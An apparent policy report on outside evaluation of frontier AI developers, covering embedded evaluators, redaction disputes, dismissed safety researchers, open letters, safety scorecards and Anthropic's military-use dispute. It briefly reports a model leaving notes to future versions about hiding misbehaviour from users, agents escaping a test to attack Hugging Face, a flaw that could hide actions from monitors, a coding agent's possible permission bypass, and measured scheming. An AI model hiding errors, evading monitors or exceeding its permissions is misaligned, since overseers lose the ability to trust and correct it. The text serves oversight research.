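Outside organisations have tested frontier models for several years. OpenAI has let other organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. METR, best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Its *Scheming research* lists its assessments for system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests what models know about biology. Its virology test covers troubleshooting in complex laboratory work, on which expert virologists with internet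 access averaged 22.1 percent for questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI.

These evaluators have usually had little time. Before OpenAI released Astra, it agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model. SecureBio cut back its plans and then got only four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that METR staff helped write, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators do less rigorous work when they have limited time, information and access to the model. They also note that the EU's Code of Practice doesn't define the "appropriate" access it calls for.

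Extra days of testing before a release would not show evaluators what happened during training or how the company's own staff use the model. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. Someone who tested only the finished model might have found no trace of this, but an embedded evaluator could look for it in the training records.

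### METR's six people at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

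METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. SecureBio is currently in the lowest tier, although it is the reviewer with the most relevant knowledge of biological weapons, the danger Anthropic has found hardest to measure. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication afterwards.

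Even METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models (how their parts fit together). These exclusions have ordinary justifications, since customers expect privacy and rivals could use details of the architecture, but together they keep a good deal of relevant information from METR. Without customer data, METR can't check for itself how often criminals use Claude, as they did in the 2025 extortion scheme. Companies tend to call their lawyers after a serious accident, so some of the frankest documents about it may be privileged. Architecture can also affect whether a model reasons in words that a monitor can read.

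Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits the working conditions but overstates METR's power. A bank cannot ask its regulator to leave, as Anthropic can with METR, and a regulator that finds something alarming can do more than write a report.

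The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. METR said in a statement that its report on Anthropic will "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work" (Reuters, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

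### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describe what each organisation will do.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
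| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; whether OpenAI's monitors recognise misbehaviour | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run; OpenAI and METR were still discussing the work on monitors |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests from the last stage of training are good enough | In 2027, also how OpenAI uses the results to decide on releases |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

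Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward, and a badly chosen reward can teach it to cheat. METR has therefore chosen a sensible subject, and it has more freedom than Apollo to investigate anything that looks odd.

Apollo will test four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that tough tests do not provoke it, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo gets relevant training code and data, records of training runs, and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unflattering.

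Apollo's researchers may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and may suggest others. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. They cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

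If an engineer mentions that a monitoring tool was switched off for a weekend, the rule gives Apollo a good reason to check the logs before publishing this, because the engineer may have misremembered. The rule works less well for facts that leave no logs. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test that led to the Hugging Face attack did not need to stop. If they had given that advice only in conversation, an outsider could have published it only with OpenAI's agreement. Anthropic's earlier dealings with METR were looser. For a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) interviewed key employees and tried to mark which of its conclusions relied on unpublished evidence.

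Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they do not keep Altman's promise. He considers the four organisations credible and their questions worth asking, and gives OpenAI credit for acting voluntarily. But Altman had promised employee-level access, as Anthropic had, and OpenAI's assessors get access only to agreed subjects. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the earlier pledge, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign of retreat. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He hopes the pilot will lead to the employee-level access Altman promised.

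Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made a more practical complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. An outsider who doesn't know what to ask for learns a lot from other people's conversations. In the Hugging Face case, different groups of OpenAI staff knew different parts of what had happened, and an evaluator with access to only one approved group could easily have missed the connection too.

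OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and they can use a set procedure to get formal statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims. These are reasonable grounds for starting small. A six-person team with the right training data may well learn more about subversion than a visitor with general access but no specific question. But they do not justify Altman's promise, because the lack of standards was already known in September.

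### How a redaction can change a conclusion

A small deletion can reverse the conclusion readers draw from a report, even if every remaining sentence is true. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model lets people switch it off, and the model complies in 98 of 100 trials. The evaluator then finds that the training data included 40,000 practice exercises almost identical to the test. An honest report would give the score, mention the exercises, and conclude that the score is little evidence of how the model would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

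Now suppose the developer removes the sentence about the exercises because rivals could learn from it how the company trains its models. That reason may be sincere, but a reader who now sees that the model complied 98 times out of 100 will probably conclude that it accepts being shut down. These numbers are invented, but the problem is real. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, has argued that only training data and evaluation logs can show whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to shutdown.

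How much the deletion misleads readers depends on what the evaluator may say about it. Apollo's terms with OpenAI would allow it to publish its conclusion that the score is weak evidence and explain that a redaction prevents readers from judging this themselves. Readers would know to distrust the score, but would have to take Apollo's word for how much. At Anthropic, METR might be able to publish the deleted sentence, because training data is not among the categories that news reports describe as off limits. Readers would have no warning if an evaluator had to keep the redaction secret.

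Companies can also leave evidence out of a report from the start, so that it never needs redacting. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerns a chapter of Anthropic's February risk report. The chapter relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, but only summarised them. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. METR had seen some of this material through other work, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right not to publish it.

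### Who chooses and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this threatens independence. Anthropic's evaluators must have suitable skills and must not, for example, own Anthropic shares or take its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. In September, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty fits these criteria less well than METR. Another part of Accenture works with Anthropic to get companies to adopt Anthropic's tools, so Accenture could lose business if Faculty published something damaging about Claude. When NPR asked about this conflict, Anthropic did not reply and Accenture referred to press releases that do not mention it.

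A similar question applies to Goodfire. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down because it thought it could do more good on its own. That suggests some independence, but Goodfire's work is supposed to be useful to OpenAI's researchers, which makes it awkward for the firm to tell the public that those researchers have a problem.

METR does not accept payment from OpenAI or any other developer for assessing the risks of frontier models, but it does accept free use of them. It has acknowledged that such benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It has to raise money elsewhere, and has announced new funding for risk assessments, incident investigations, and research on whether AI is beginning to improve itself.

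Refusing fees protects evaluators from some pressure, but their dependence on companies for access is a stronger source of it. An accountant who loses a client can find another, while METR would have very few places to go if two or three frontier developers stopped inviting it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Evaluators can turn down bad terms, but then they learn nothing, and a less strict competitor may accept those terms.

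### The bargaining over publication

Despite the public promises of editorial freedom, both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible in its talks with some evaluators, and a week later it announced the agreement with METR.

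Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Even if these replies are accurate, a company can influence a report a great deal by deciding what counts as confidential. Reuters saw one existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

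The fear of leaks is reasonable, because METR works with several competitors and has seen unreleased models from more than one of them. METR (2026) describes precautions including approved devices for most of its services and controls that let its researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to study. Such measures can prevent a stolen file or a careless email, but evaluators will still remember good ideas they see. This is probably what worries the companies most, although their own engineers also take good ideas with them when they move to rivals.

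In September more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for this work. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. If evaluators insist on the same conditions, a developer can't pick whichever one asks for least. This gives evaluators some of the bargaining power Kokotajlo says they lack, as long as enough of them refuse to work on worse terms.

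### Friends, spouses and effective altruists

Critics also complain that the evaluators all know one another. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some people at METR have been criticized for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members see advanced AI as a threat to humanity. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR.

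AI companies and safety officials reply, correctly, that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well placed to test its models. People in other industries use the same arguments to defend the revolving door.

The complaint is that evaluators might exaggerate a danger because they believe AI could kill everyone, or play one down because they have friends and future employers at the companies. There is better evidence for the second worry, since METR and Redwood Research admitted that concern about future invitations had influenced their Hugging Face report. The two biases don't necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator could be alarmist about AI in general but gentle with a particular company.

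A group with a common outlook may also share blind spots. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Axios that many evaluations concentrate on performance and neglect questions such as how often a model writes insecure software. Firms like his could widen the range of questions, though they also have clients to please. Publishing enough evidence for people with different opinions to check the evaluators' reasoning is a more useful protection, which makes the disputes over redaction even more important.

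### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI cannot fire METR's staff, but it can let its agreement with an evaluator end, which takes four months in Apollo's case. It can also fire its own employees who talk to evaluators.

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures, in a statement quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

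Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He says managers told him in person that he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he understood as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable, and the researchers say in their open letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing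 anything, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied on 9 October, the day after the letter. Its research leaders said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They added that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that many of its researchers already worked productively with such organisations. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement. OpenAI did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

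Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have good legal reasons for saying little. But the three researchers were prominent critics inside the company, and OpenAI has asked the public to trust an investigation it has not shown to anyone. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, and he expects employees to speak less freely whatever the truth is.

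He is probably right about the effect. If the person whose job was to talk to METR does not know which conversation he lost that job over, his former colleagues are unlikely to know which conversations are safe. Apollo's agreement solves part of this problem by listing the employees who have permission to talk. But OpenAI would also know from the list whom to suspect if an awkward fact got out. Private interviews like those METR proposed would protect staff better, provided the evaluator could use what it heard without naming the source.

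### What the tests can establish

An evaluator with perfect access would still be limited by the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to generalize results far beyond the specific settings in which researchers test a model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that uncertainty grows as evaluators move from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together. The Hugging Face attack is among the harder cases to evaluate because it involved hundreds of agents working together.

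Models also increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo in which researchers measured how often models took "covert actions", deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to their task. After the researchers trained two models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting, the rate fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. The training may have made the models more honest, but it may also have made them better at noticing tests, which OpenAI acknowledged could have distorted the results.

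Embedded access partly solves this problem, because evaluators can compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work inside the company, where it has less reason to suspect that it is being tested. But a sample of records cannot rule out rare subversion. If Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen records and found no subversion, it could say with 95 percent confidence that subversion occurs in fewer than about one run in 1,000, using a standard rule of thumb that divides three by the number of records. OpenAI's review of its agents after the Hugging Face attack covered billions of runs, and at that rate every billion runs would include a million cases of subversion. To lower the limit to one in a million, Apollo would need about three million records, far more than six people can read in four months, so an AI would have to do most of the reading. The calculation also assumes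 that the reader recognises subversion on seeing it.

So Apollo is more likely to disprove the claim that models have not attempted subversion than to prove it, because one clear example would refute it. A sample with no examples would still be useful, but it could only show that frequent subversion is unlikely. Mallen thinks there is now "pretty strong evidence" that when current models cheat on a task, they are not pursuing some long-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, one of OpenAI's new assessors, told NPR that evaluations are among the best evidence about the safety of models, but that it is hard to say at any given time whether they are sufficient.

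### Findings so far

The most concrete published findings about a developer's internal safeguards come from a pilot that began before either pledge. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but they were escorted on site and their OpenAI devices stayed in the building. Besides the flaw that could have hidden hundreds of actions from the monitors, they found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass its security limits and act with all of its user's permissions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

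Two people found all this in three weeks, which supports embedding evaluators in companies but also suggests that the monitoring system was weak as it stood in July. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to disclose what OpenAI redacted from it. They said they expected more openness in future.

Earlier in the year, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public information it could include in the public report. METR intends to repeat the exercise at regular intervals instead of waiting for model releases,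 so it could catch a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

Apollo has not said when its work at OpenAI will begin. Even if its team had started on the day of the announcement, the four months would run until mid-March 2027.

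## Employees, campaigners and watchdog groups

Apollo Research has a contract that lets it read some of OpenAI's training records. Most people who want AI companies to behave differently have no such access and no power to force the companies to change. Some organise letters or publicly grade the companies, and a few reveal what they saw while working at one.

### What the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for

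On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control*.

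The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace. The letter does not list these tools, but they would presumably include ways for one country to check how much computing another is using to train new models, since few governments would slow down without them.

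The AI workers who signed were requesting tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary, but were not yet asking for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers*, described this more accurately than Gold (2026), who told CNN's audience in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development* that they were asking for one.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Mowshowitz credits the letter's careful wording for the number of signatures. The letter separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, used "pace" instead of "pause", and did not spell out how bad the danger might be, so people could sign it for very different reasons. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the pacing tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of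 Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI believed humanity had to slow the race to survive. Their signatures show wide support for preparing, but the letter gives officials little idea of what to build.

The signatories also had more power than most petitioners. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who can change what their own companies do but not what rivals or other countries do. Junior staff took little risk in signing a letter that their bosses had signed. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees took more of a risk when they signed another letter urging their employers to resist military pressure (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*).

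### What the letter changed and what the break-ins changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI's statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, says that AI development may accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world will need to pace it. Gold reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, although senior people at both companies had signed the letter.

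The timing makes the letter's influence hard to measure. OpenAI had admitted a week earlier that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On the day the letter appeared, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and he linked this to the models that had escaped. Axios reports that he also said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, so by his account the letter did not cause that pause. Demis Hassabis had also proposed his standards body before the letter came out, and Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had supported it.

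The attack probably helped the letter too. Dawn Song, a Meta vice president who signed it, cited ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke out. But the letter is about automated research and does not mention the attack. Its organisers probably started before OpenAI's admission, because finding more than 1,100 signatories in the week after it would have been difficult.

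John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. For a belief to be common knowledge, each person must hold it and also know that the others hold it. Whether this helps depends on what the companies want. In a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is each company's best choice whatever the others do, learning that rivals also dislike the race changes nothing. But some companies may be willing to hold back if everyone else does, and may race only because they expect the others to. For them, a list of rivals' chief scientists who favour coordination is useful, though it does not guarantee that those rivals would keep an agreement.

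Amodei used the letter's phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and he now wants Congress to make leading developers wait before they use new models for AI research. His proposal is more specific than anything in the letter, but it is weak evidence of the letter's influence because he had signed the letter and presumably already agreed with it. The voluntary accord that President Trump and AI companies signed that month covers how the companies oversee themselves. Even if all the companies kept to it, the accord would not give governments a way to slow the whole field.

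### The six-month pause that nobody took

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, organised an open letter in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

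No leading laboratory announced such a pause and no government imposed one. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, within months. The letter called for a verifiable pause that included every important developer, but nobody had a reliable way to verify one. The 2026 signatories made a less dramatic but more practical request for the means to do so.

Boulanin and colleagues cite the 2023 letter among the reactions to generative AI that helped start a wider discussion of how people could misuse civilian systems. ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have started much of that discussion anyway, just as the attack on Hugging Face would have alarmed people without a letter. The later letter won the support of two leading developers almost at once, but supporting a tool that does not exist yet is a much smaller commitment for a company than stopping a training run.

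### Grading companies on their promises

Watchdog groups compare what companies promise with what they do, much as Stop Killer Robots keeps count of where governments stand on autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute publishes one of the best-known scorecards. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the July edition, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas:

- risk assessment, including tests for dangerous capabilities;
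- current harms;
- safety frameworks;
- existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control;
- governance and accountability;
- information sharing.

The institute collects public documents and surveys the companies. Seven outside experts then award the grades. The July edition used evidence up to 3 June, so it does not cover the attack on Hugging Face or the training pauses that followed.

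| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | – | F | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28 in the Future of Life Institute summary, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. If all seven experts graded all six areas and every grade counted equally, raising about three of the 42 grades slightly would have kept OpenAI at a C+. The gap between Anthropic, at 2.66, and Mistral, at 0.33, is much harder to dismiss.

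There is little sign that the grades have changed what companies do. The institute names no company that changed a practice because of its score. Meta's grade rose, and the reviewers praised its more detailed safety framework. But Meta was one of five companies that published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, and those deadlines seem a likelier reason than the wish for a better grade. Legal requirements do not fully explain the grades, though, since Mistral is based in the EU and came last.

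The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. The index could not stop the retreat, but it showed legislators that four companies had changed their policies. A legislator who read only Anthropic's explanation of its new policy might think it was the only one.

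A scorecard mostly measures what companies publish or choose to tell the graders. Graders can notice when a company deletes a promise, but they would probably miss a company that breaks a promise still posted on its website, unless an insider speaks up.

### A former Meta executive and the Senate

Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked on global policy at Facebook (now Meta) until 2017, published a critical memoir in March 2025. Meta quickly persuaded an arbitrator to bar her from promoting the book, because she had signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left the company. In April she nevertheless told a US Senate subcommittee that Facebook had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other technologies from 2015, while it was trying to enter the Chinese market. She also linked those briefings to later reports that Chinese researchers had adapted Meta's Llama models for military use. Meta called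 her testimony false.

Her evidence is strongest on the briefings, because she could describe company discussions that no outsider had seen. It is much weaker on Llama, which Meta first released in 2023, six years after she left. Chinese researchers could download the model like anyone else, so they had little need for briefings from 2015. Whistleblowers often mix what they saw with what they infer from it, and investigators have to separate the two.

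The immediate results were a public hearing and a lot of publicity for the book that Meta had stopped her from promoting. The hearing put her account on record but did not establish who was right. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute calls Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but says the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, and after press coverage the company released most former employees from theirs. His complaint was narrow enough that OpenAI could easily resolve it and outsiders could easily check that it had. Current employees have more to lose, as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 showed. California now protects some AI workers who report catastrophic risks, though.

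### Countries where the state does little

Most of these campaigns take place in rich countries with a free press, but the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 countries. Researchers in each country recorded government policies on AI, whether governments carried them out, and what civil society groups did between November 2023 and September 2025. The index concerns governments and human rights, and does not grade AI companies or test for dual-use dangers, so it offers only indirect evidence of whether civil society groups could detect a dangerous model.

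Almost every government had made some commitment to responsible AI, but the average score was only about 35 out of 100. Where a country had a policy on a topic, the researchers found evidence of government action in 55 percent of cases, and in only 45 percent in developing countries. Adams and colleagues conclude that civil society often becomes essential where governments fail to carry out their policies, because it exposes harm and represents the people affected. They add that it cannot replace state accountability, and that it needs money, information and official channels for exerting influence.

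They do not test the first part of this conclusion, but their scores allow a rough check. South Africa fits it well, with about 11 out of 100 for government policy and 44 for civil society engagement, but many poorer countries do not. Of 23 countries with a policy score below 2, 17 scored below 5 for civil society engagement and none scored above 17. Chad and Liberia scored zero. One of the five parts of the engagement score measures whether the government lets groups take part, so a government that excludes them lowers the score directly. Even so, the figures suggest that civil society organisations often do not emerge to meet the need that weak government creates.

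Civil society groups are also needed when the government is the danger. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that 35 governments had used AI in ways that posed unacceptable risks to human rights or democracy. More than half of those cases involved mass biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition in public places. The list includes Britain, Canada and Australia but not Turkmenistan, which may reflect differences in people's freedom to report abuses more than differences in how governments behave. The researchers warn that abuses can go unrecorded where civil society is weak.

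Governments could make this work easier by consulting civil society groups. Of the 73 countries with a national AI policy, 37 did so while drafting it, and 25 gave the groups a continuing role. Adams and colleagues also want public money for independent researchers, labour groups and digital rights organisations. Groups that work on dual-use risks have a further problem. Boulanin and colleagues found that civil society's guidance on responsible AI rarely mentions international security, apart from material on weapons. They also found that the guidance is mostly in English, so it would be of little help to a university in Chad, where the official languages are French and Arabic.

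### Donors, priorities and voters

Critics argue that a few rich donors decide which of these groups exist. The Future of Life Institute got most of its wealth from one 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, then worth about $665 million, from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network. More such money may come from AI companies' own staff. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic employees, many of them about to become very rich, are looking for causes to support. If they keep their shares, a watchdog that takes their donations will depend on people who lose money when its criticism succeeds.

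Donors do not always get favourable reports, however. The Canadian and British governments helped pay for the Global Index on Responsible AI, and it marked both countries down for their use of high-risk AI. A large gift paid upfront can also make a group more independent than yearly grants would, because the donor cannot threaten to withhold it.

The Future of Life Institute has a different conflict of interest. In early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, according to the news list in its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. Bad grades for companies help that campaign. The institute's seven reviewers include Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, which helped to organise "Pacing the Frontier". They also include established academics from Berkeley, Oxford and Beijing, and the institute publishes its criteria. But it keeps each reviewer's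 grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the campaigners graded more harshly than the others. Publishing the individual grades without names would help.

Critics also say the best-funded groups care too much about speculative disasters. After the 2023 letter, researchers including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that it dwelt on imagined future systems while AI was already harming workers and spreading discrimination. Adams and colleagues see a similar imbalance among governments, which have written rules on technical safety faster than rules on surveillance or abuse. The Future of Life Institute's index has nine indicators for current harms and only four for existential safety, so it is less one-sided than this criticism suggests. In his foreword to the Global Index, Vilas Dhar, who runs a foundation that funds work on AI, criticises donors in general for preferring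 literacy campaigns and conferences, which are easy to measure and offend few people, to paying for organisations that challenge governments and companies.

Nobody elected any of these groups, and more than a thousand well-paid engineers are not a fair sample of the public. This matters less while the groups cannot impose their wishes on others. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked a government to act, and a company that gets an F can ignore the grade. The companies are also unelected, and their decisions affect everyone. The objection becomes stronger once a private group gets formal power, such as a seat on an oversight board or control over who may see hazardous data. The public should then be able to find out who chose the group, who pays it and who can remove it.

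## Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. One of the government's main complaints about Anthropic's executives in early 2026 was that nobody had elected them. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and declared it a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether he could make that declaration.

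### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

The fullest public account of the dispute is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the military began using a special version called Claude Gov. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

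That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Amodei gave different reasons for each limit. He thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

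Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, describes the terms as much stricter. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him claiming on CNBC in November that they ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. But RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permitted. Lin also reports only two restrictions that Anthropic refused to give up, so Michael probably overstates them.

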